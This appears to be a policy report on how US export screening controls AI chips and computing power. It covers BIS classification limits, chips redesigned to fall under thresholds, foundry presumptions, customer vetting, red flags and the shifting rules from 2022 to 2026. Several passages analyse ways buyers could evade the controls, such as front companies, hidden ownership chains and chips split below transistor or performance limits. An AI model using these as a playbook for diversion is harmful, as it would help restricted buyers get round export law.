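# Whether export screening can control AI chips and the computing power they provide

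## What export screening covers and how AI chips reach their users

Export screening means checking a product, its buyer, its destination and its intended use to decide whether the export is allowed. Companies and governments share this work for AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. They screen before a sale and in some cases check again after delivery. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover many chips that foreign factories make for foreign buyers.

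### Why AI chips count as dual-use goods

BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the EAR, applies the term "dual-use" to items that have both commercial applications and military or proliferation applications, where proliferation means the spread of weapons of mass destruction. AI chips are dual-use because the same hardware can serve either purpose. For example, a server that ranks products for an online shop can also train a model for an intelligence service.

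US officials have become more specific over time about what they want to prevent. BIS said its 2022 and 2023 chip rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, lists the uses of concern: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (The rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI", the US government's replacement for "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434.) It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick goods or posts to show a user, because BIS considers that they pose no comparable threat.

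In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a long effort with a wider aim, which is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. Screening against military use has to establish what a customer does with its chips, which is hard to observe, while limiting a country's supply of computing power requires knowing only who the customer is and how much it gets.

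The chip rules lean towards the second approach. Many licence requirements depend on whether a company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The D:5 countries, which include China, are under a US arms embargo.

### The legal terms

The EAR attach duties to certain movements of goods, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export. If the buyer then sends it to Malaysia, that shipment between two foreign countries is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner passes it to another firm in Malaysia, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. A server sent to China through Singapore counts as an export to China, because a stop on the way does not change the legal destination.

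Each of these steps may require a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, standing permissions that a company can use without applying if it meets the stated conditions. BIS warns readers not to confuse whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the agency has jurisdiction over it, with whether a given shipment needs a licence. For example, a chip that is always subject to the EAR may need a licence for only one of its shipments.

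The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and the end use is what that person uses it for. Forwarding agents and intermediaries are not end users, so a reseller's name on an order does not establish who the end user is.

Many duties apply only where a company has "knowledge", which under the BIS definition includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer this awareness when a company consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts, so a seller gains no protection by declining to ask. If a seller asks and the buyer deceives it with plausible papers, the seller is in a much better legal position, but the chips still go to the wrong place.

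### How US law reaches chips made abroad

BIS claims jurisdiction over all items in the United States and over US-origin items anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US components exceed a set share of their value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations. A chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia might meet none of these tests, but the foreign direct product rule still covers it because of the US tools and know-how used to design or make it.

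The rule sets two conditions for advanced computing items, which are AI chips above the performance limits in US rules and the servers that contain them. The first is that the item must be of a listed type and must be either the immediate product of specified US technology or software, or the output of a plant that is itself such a product. A plant also qualifies if a "major component" of it is such a product. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine derived from US technology can therefore bring a production line's AI chips under the EAR, whoever owns the factory.

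The second condition concerns the chip's destination, and BIS has widened it. The November 2024 text covered chips bound for certain restricted countries, or for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or Country Group D:5. Since January 2025 the rule has covered chips bound for anywhere in the world, so this condition now excludes almost nothing. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope.

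US export rules can apply to chips abroad, but enforcing them there can be difficult. US agencies often say that "the law follows the goods", a phrase that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) quote in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of ways to confirm where chips are and who uses them. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller on its own authority, but in a criminal case the Justice Department must seek an indictment and then extradition. Tracing a foreign company's chips would require access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which Avellar and Grunewald doubt is practical without formal cooperation between governments.

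### From the designer to the cloud customer

A company such as NVIDIA designs the chip and hires others to make it. A foundry forms the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging company assembles and tests the finished part. Both have a screening duty under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They must presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data centre chip unless they can overcome the presumption. In an April notice, BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome it, which involve an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or a designer that meets set criteria. The duty is meant to catch restricted firms that order a powerful chip under an innocent description. It does not cover later buyers, and the foundry no longer sees the chip after delivery.

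The designer then works out which controls apply to the chip and vets the company buying it. Avellar and Grunewald describe several routes from there. Some customers buy directly from NVIDIA. Others buy a finished server from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Still others buy through a few large distributors (notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), which supply smaller resellers around the world and rarely sell to the final customer themselves.

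On the direct route, the chip designer deals with the final buyer. When sales go through intermediaries, the designer vets the server builder, the builder vets the distributor, the distributor vets the reseller, and perhaps only the reseller meets the company that wants the machines. The firms with the largest compliance departments then know the end user mainly through statements that others pass up the chain.

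According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends diversion, which means moving the chips to a buyer, place or use that BIS has not authorised. Sellers must investigate further if they see warning signs, or "red flags", in a transaction. Foreign resellers are liable for their own conduct.

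Freight firms handle the shipments and their paperwork. Before an export from the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can consult the filing, but the public cannot. This system covers exports from the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia would not normally appear in it. Private companies abroad hold most of the evidence of that shipment, which includes invoices, air waybills or bills of lading, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts.

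A data centre's operator knows which chips it has, but BIS often does not. Licence applications and export filings show BIS how much sellers have shipped over time, which may differ from what the data centre holds today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, a class of approved buyers, must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS may check a buyer abroad before it grants a licence, or verify the goods after shipment, though its officials must act with due care in another country's jurisdiction.

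The last link is the cloud customer, who rents computing power over a network and never takes possession of a chip. The chip seller's customer is the data centre company. Only that company can see who its own customers are, and they may be passing the capacity on to someone else. Rental also moves no goods across a border, so rules about shipments fit it poorly. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that give large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau.

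### The rules since 2022

BIS built the present system in stages and reversed some of them:

- October 2022: BIS placed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking items, as it recounted in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- October 2023: BIS kept the China-wide licence requirement, closed loopholes and added products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).
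- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing framework for the whole world, and a day later the presumption for foundries and packaging companies.
- May 2025: BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was shelving the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a different regime, as Morrison Foerster recount.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, on conditions that, in the text printed in the Federal Register (2026), include customer checks against unauthorised remote access.
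- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that bears on how sellers vet their buyers.
- November 2026: BIS introduced the control on remote access, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

In the eighteen months between the announcement of May 2025 and the formal repeal, companies could not always tell from the EAR which checks BIS expected. The EAR as published in August 2026 still contained a provision on AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from a framework that BIS had said it would not enforce. Parts of that framework also restated older guidance, and Morrison Foerster reports that it was unclear which of those parts remained valid.

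### Four tests of adequacy

No screening system stops every determined smuggler, but Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. A fair assessment therefore needs more than a count of known failures, so this report uses four tests.

Export screening has to cover the routes buyers use, and it has to be updated as those routes change. A licence requirement for shipments to China does not stop a Chinese company from using a server in Malaysia over the internet, unless another rule covers rental. Buyers who meet an obstacle on one route have reason to try another.

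Screening depends on the checker having true information, but a company can forge documents or hide its owners behind a series of other firms. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. The sales chain makes the problem worse, because the party with the legal duty to ask may be several transactions away from the party that knows the answer.

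Verification can reveal a violation, but somebody then has to investigate it and impose a penalty. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they judge that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully solve these problems. BIS already has the authority to compare export papers with shipping records, but they find it unclear how systematically it does so.

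One test of a check is how much it burdens lawful trade. Honest buyers also face delay, paperwork and intrusive inspections, and these burdens can lead a government to drop a rule. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Limiting this burden often conflicts with broad coverage. The licence requirement for five more countries blocks some diversion routes, but it also burdens every legitimate data centre project there. BIS eased that burden for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that certain reports are filed, but left it in place for local firms.

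## Deciding which chips and technologies need a licence

Export screening begins with classification, in which a company matches its product to an entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. AI chips belong to entry 3A090, which sets numerical limits instead of naming products. The chip's designer normally compares its own chip with these limits. Later checks depend on the result, because a chip below the limits can go to most buyers without a licence.

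### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a single figure for a chip's computing power. BIS defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist mostly of this arithmetic. Each counts as two operations on a datasheet, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length. The bit length is the size in bits of the largest number the chip multiplies in each operation. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or with 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

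The rules for calculating total processing performance (TPP) prevent a designer from picking a conveniently low figure. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The designer must add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. That area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding memory or cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

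For example, Nvidia advertises that its H100, a widely used data centre chip, can perform 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS uses the figure for ordinary dense calculations, which is half that, or about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

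### The limits in entry 3A090

BIS (2023) set the present limits for processors in October 2023, and the January 2025 text of the entry repeats them:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

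A chip is covered if it meets the criteria in any one row. The H100 has more than three times the TPP threshold in the first row, so it falls under part a, which covers the most powerful chips. Part b covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models.

The designer must then decide whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. If it is not, and its TPP is below 4,800, entry 3A090 does not apply. This exclusion mainly protects trade in consumer products such as graphics cards for games. It also makes the classification depend partly on how a company presents its product, although two chips with the same TPP can do the same arithmetic regardless of how they are marketed.

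In 2023, BIS created a licence exception that lets sellers export part b chips, and powerful chips not meant for data centres, without a full licence application. The seller must notify BIS before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, and BIS then has 25 days to review the notice with other agencies.

The maker of a server or other product containing the chip must also classify that product. Related entries cover computers that contain 3A090 chips, along with software and technology for developing or producing them. Finally, the seller looks up the destination. Since November 2026, part a chips have needed a licence for countries in BIS's groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5, and for the five countries that BIS added for diversion risk. Exceptions apply to some close partners and to US-owned companies. BIS decides separately whether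 to grant the licence, and for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that decision now depends on conditions attached to sales to China.

Companies complained about the difficulty of this work from the start. One told BIS that only a few specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it accepted that its original technical notes allowed several ways of calculating performance. It introduced TPP partly to remove that ambiguity.

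### Redesigned chips

The October 2022 rule instead covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a threshold described in Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*. The data-speed test made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between them leave chips idle.

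Nvidia responded by cutting chip-to-chip bandwidth. The A800 was an A100 limited to 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with the same limit. Their peak 8-bit computing speed did not change. According to Fierce Sensors' *Biden rules would hurt advanced chip sales to China by Nvidia, others*, Intel did something similar on a smaller scale.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies developed the A800 and H800 legally to keep selling in China. But BIS concluded that the chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 it removed the bandwidth test, which ended their unlicensed sale to China.

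If the rule had limited only total processing performance (TPP), designers could have made smaller chips and sold more of them. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that BIS added performance density to discourage this. Suppose a company divides an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, which is under the 4,800 limit, but it also has only a quarter of the area, so its density remains 19.4 and it still needs a licence under part a.

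A designer can escape the density test only by getting less computing power from the same area of advanced silicon, which is an expensive way to make a chip. *Wafer Wars Deciphering Latest Restrictions*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted that Nvidia therefore could not make another China-specific chip and would have to go back to something like its V100 from 2017.

Nvidia made such a chip anyway, the H20, which uses the same large die as the H100 with much of its computing capacity switched off. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit in part b.1. Its density is about 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2 in part b.2. SemiAnalysis was nearly right about computing power, since the V100's TPP was about 2,000, but the H20 has far better memory than the V100, and even than the H100.

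The table compares the China versions with the originals, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

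Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained model is answering users. The chip must read the model's weights from memory for each piece of text it produces, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was weak for training but strong for this work, and neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia to tell it that exports to China of the H20, and of other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, needed a licence. The government did not change the limits in the entry.

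The first round of redesigned chips was on sale for about a year before BIS changed the rule, and the H20 for longer. Any fixed limit leads to some delay like this, because designers know from the published number exactly how much they may offer. But a fixed limit also lets a company work out in advance whether a sale is lawful. Individual letters let the government react faster but give companies much less warning.

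### What a per-chip limit misses

Entry 3A090 applies to each chip separately, but AI developers care about total computing power. About seven H20s have the same combined TPP as one H100. A buyer using seven H20s needs more electricity, space and networking, and loses some of the theoretical performance in coordinating the chips, but the entry does not limit how many it may buy.

The density test also does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, the lowest figure in the table of limits. If the company in the earlier example divided its H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,583, so the entry would cover none of them, however dense they were. BIS would count their combined TPP if the company put all ten into one package, but the company could sell them separately for use side by side on a circuit board. Since 2023 the entry has had no test for the speed of the links between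 chips. Such tiny chips would be an awkward product, and the extra cost is probably a better deterrent than the rule.

Some BIS controls apply to whole systems. A separate rule covers items going into a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defines as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) The rule depends on the seller's knowledge, which is often poor. One company told BIS that a customer could start with a system below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that it did not expect sellers to collect statements from every computer user in China, only to consider information that reached them in the normal course of business. The November 2026 rule goes further in counting chips together, setting a data-centre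 total of 12,000,000 TPP that applies to remote access.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip needs memory that can feed it data quickly. Manufacturers stack several memory dies and place the stack next to the processor, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A company that can make processors but cannot get HBM will struggle to build a competitive AI chip, so controls on memory can also limit China's own chip production.

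BIS began to control HBM stacks in December 2024 under a new part of the entry, 3A090.c. It covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as bandwidth in gigabytes a second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. A stack of 100 square millimetres is therefore controlled if it is faster than 200 gigabytes a second, and a stack built to the HBM3 standard reaches about 819. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports BIS's view that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. In effect, BIS controlled the whole product category, which makes it harder to redesign a product to get under the limit than if the limit fell between two existing products.

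Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that BIS also brought HBM stacks under the foreign direct product rule, which matters because the leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Stacks going to Macau or a D:5 country need a licence, though an exception allows some shipments without one.

BIS does not apply its memory control, 3A090.c, to a package that contains both memory and logic if the package's main function is processing. The H20 contained excellent HBM, but the control did not cover it. A buyer who cannot order HBM separately may still be able to get it in a processor that is below the processor limits.

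BIS also restricts the supply of equipment to plants that make advanced memory. In December 2024 it changed its definition of these plants, replacing "18 nanometre half-pitch" with figures from an industry roadmap. Six weeks later it found that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that real memory chips of that generation had larger cells, so the new definition would have missed some plants that BIS meant to restrict. It therefore raised the limit for cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, lowered the limit for memory density and added a test based on the number of vertical connections through each die.

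### The Huawei dies

All these limits depend on the company doing the classification having an honest description of the chip. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. The US had added Huawei in 2019 to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified items, and TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

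The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo was not yet on the list when it placed the order, so checking its name against the list then would have found no match.

Foundries already had a warning sign to look for. BIS had told them in 2023 to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. In January 2025 BIS explained why this was not enough:

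- A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can still exceed the limits in entry 3A090.
- A customer can order dies just below the threshold from the foundry and have another company package them into something more powerful.
- The foundry's contract may forbid it to examine the customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway.

BIS added that the danger was "not hypothetical", since Chinese companies had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies.

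### What foundries and packaging firms must now presume

In January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof by introducing a presumption that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it is made with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process or uses non-planar transistors. The presumption is deliberately far too broad, since it covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops. The rule then provides ways to exclude ordinary products.

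One way is for the foundry to rely on a datasheet from an "approved" designer, a company that US agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. An "authorised" designer can also vouch for its own chip. Authorised designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and no Chinese parent, and the foundry must report their details and orders to BIS every quarter. Under the original rule, from 13 April 2026 a designer could use authorised status only after applying for approval, and then for only 180 days.

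The alternative is to certify that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and so can an approved packaging company. For chips without HBM, the threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose these tests because the companies can verify them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. A 250-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre would have at most 25 billion transistors and would pass. The estimate is usually too high, and in borderline cases the foundry can use design software for a more exact count.

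BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the transistor threshold is an advanced AI chip. That may be true of the chips companies make today, but a chip could pass the transistor test and still belong to 3A090.a. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A chip with a third of its transistors and a third of its computing power would have about 27 billion transistors and a TPP of about 5,280, which is above the 4,800 limit. This is a rough estimate, because chips do not scale down so evenly, but it suggests how somebody might try to get round the test.

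The November 2026 rule closes the transistor routes to some designers, as 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews. Neither the foundry nor an approved packaging company can now clear a chip by certifying its transistor count if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the approved or authorised designer route remains. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chip designs into pieces below the threshold and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

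This moves the check from the chip to the company that designed it. A front company can redesign a chip to contain 29 billion transistors more easily than it can pass a government review, if the reviewers find out who owns the company. But the change also affects honest firms. Under the January 2025 criteria, authorised designers could not be headquartered in any of the five newly listed countries, so a small Singaporean company with a harmless chip would apparently need BIS's approval or a licence. Chinese-owned designers could not obtain authorised or approved status under those criteria. If BIS has kept the criteria, even a phone chip from such a company may now need a licence.

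According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor routes. 이 expects the change to hurt the Korean companies that served them. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved are Korean, including Samsung. BIS defends the change as giving the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

### The short-lived control on model weights

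For a time BIS also controlled model weights, which the chips are used to produce. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Ten thousand H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed would perform that many operations in about 58 days, though real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

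The reasoning for controlling model weights was that chip controls achieve little if a company can train a model where chips are plentiful and send the weights to a restricted buyer. But weights are much harder to screen than chips. They are a computer file, which a thief or dishonest employee can copy while the owner still has the original. No factory or freight company handles them, and generally only the developer knows how much computing power the training used.

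BIS never tested the control on model weights. The November 2026 rule removed it (entry 4E091) along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, Morrison Foerster reports. The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry specifically for model weights, so US controls again mainly cover hardware and access to it.

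## How sellers check who is buying

A company whose chip or server needs a licence for some buyers has to find out whether a customer is one of them. Compliance departments call this "know your customer", or KYC. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters today mostly collect documents. They ask for the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some check the answers against local business registers.

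Suppose a company in the Philippines, founded in 2024, asks a server builder for 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. The Philippines is not one of the countries where every buyer of these chips needs a licence, so the decision depends on who the buyer is and what it will do with the servers.

### Matching names against lists

The seller can start by checking the buyer against the US government's lists of restricted parties. Avellar and Grunewald name the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. If the buyer is on the Entity List, the seller can still apply for a licence, but BIS generally presumes that it will refuse.

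This search is cheap and quick, but it finds only companies that officials have already identified. It would probably find no match for the two-year-old Philippine company in the example, whoever is behind it. A company on a government list can register a new firm far faster than the government can investigate that firm and publish its name. A name check would have missed Sophgo for the same reason.

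BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its general guidance for sellers, includes two warning signs meant to catch such successor companies. One is a new customer whose senior managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a listed company. The other is a new customer that wants a product the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the list. Both work best when the supplier used to deal with the listed company and remembers the people or the product. A front company can avoid both signs by ordering standard servers from a supplier that has never dealt with its backers.

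### Tracing the owners

The seller must also find the buyer's ultimate parent. Suppose a holding company in Singapore owns the Philippine buyer, and a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The servers then need a licence, even though none of the three companies is on any list. A seller that checks only the buyer's immediate owner will miss the Shenzhen company.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) treats it as a warning sign in itself if a seller cannot determine where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, or if the customer refuses to disclose this. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises sellers to look for the ultimate beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company.

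BIS made this duty more explicit in the November 2026 rule. Chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This check goes further than the headquarters test. A buyer whose top company is in Singapore might pass that test while Chinese investors hold a large minority stake, but the seller would at least have to find out about the stake.

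### Comparing the order with the business

The seller next asks whether the order makes sense for the buyer. BIS's general guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Buyers of AI chips are harder to judge, because a data centre company with no history may be a front or an ordinary start-up.

BIS advises sellers to obtain a signed certification from the customer before doing business. Its 2025 guidance suggests that the customer state whether it will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power. The customer should also give the address where it will install them and promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. The seller then looks for mistakes and mismatches, such as a telephone number from a different country.

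Some of the claims are about physical facts, which are harder to fake than a line of business. BIS recommends asking the data centre to attest in writing that it has the infrastructure to run the servers, and it tells sellers to give extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts or more. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 1,000 servers in the example would need roughly 10 megawatts before cooling. A virtual office in Manila could not supply that. BIS describes a site visit or an inspection by an independent auditor as best practice for confirming the attestation. Even if the data centre is real and can run the servers, the buyer can still send them elsewhere after delivery.

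### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS lets the seller rely on what the customer has told it, with no general duty to verify it, unless something looks suspicious or a specific rule requires more. If the seller notices a red flag, it must look into the suspicious circumstances before it goes ahead.

The general list of red flags from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had grown to 29 by September 2025. Some are decades old and apply to any product, such as a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item, refuses routine installation or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added 11 for AI chips. They include a buyer with almost no online presence, an address shared with a listed party, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

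Two of the 11 flags are very broad. One applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other to customers that did but whose purchases have since grown significantly. Demand has risen so much since 2022 that few large buyers avoid both. A seller that took these flags literally would investigate nearly every customer, and would soon learn to dismiss them if they appeared on every order. Flags for specific oddities, such as a missing installation address, probably distinguish honest from dishonest buyers better. But BIS publishes all 11, so a careful smuggler can build a credible website and rent an office before placing an order.

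After its inquiry, the seller reviews all the information again. If the buyer has explained the red flags, the seller may ship. If doubts remain, BIS tells the seller to refuse the sale, or to send everything it knows to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of the violation. The seller makes this judgement itself, and it loses the sale if it decides against the buyer.

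BIS tells sellers not to "self-blind", which means avoiding information about a sale in order to escape the checking procedure. For example, a manager may not tell the sales team to keep customers from discussing where the servers will go. BIS says such a policy would usually hurt the company in an enforcement case. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company, so a salesperson who hears something suspicious needs a way to report it to a senior company official. The ban covers information that would reach the company in the normal course of business, and a seller with no red flags does not have to look for more.

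### The affiliates rule

For years, restrictions on a listed company largely did not apply to its subsidiaries. *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the restrictions extended to branch offices and other parts of the company that were not "legally distinct" from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary was legally distinct, so a seller could treat it as a different customer.

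BIS changed this at the end of September 2025. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed parties. The rule also covered affiliates of military end users and of some parties under Treasury sanctions. It counted indirect holdings and added owners' stakes together, so a buyer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another was restricted. A seller that knew a buyer had a listed owner had to work out the percentage owned or, if it could not, obtain any licence that the owner's listing would require.

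The rule removed an easy way round the list, but it required sellers to investigate shareholdings in countries where records can be poor. The law firm Fenwick notes that it took effect immediately, apart from a limited temporary licence, and caused difficulty for businesses without ready access to ownership data. A company on the list could still avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a buyer to 49 per cent, or by having a friendly firm that it did not own place the order.

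The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Treasury Secretary announced its suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025, and the White House confirmed it two days later, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025). The suspension was part of a trade deal with China and was originally set to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). BIS later extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries.

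For now, the list restrictions apply only to the parties and addresses on the lists. This matters less for AI chips than for many other goods, because a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for them whether or not its parent is listed. The suspension leaves a larger gap for products below the limits in entry 3A090 and for listed companies based outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

### The headquarters test and the year of doubt

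BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023. It required a licence to send advanced computing items to any business that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the business itself was. This closed a route by which a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country to which exports needed no licence.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips, those in part a of the entry, to another section of the EAR and merged it into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce that rule. The headquarters requirement for part a chips now existed only in the unenforced provision, while the requirement for the weaker part b chips remained in the old section. A seller could therefore conclude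 that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the most powerful ones.

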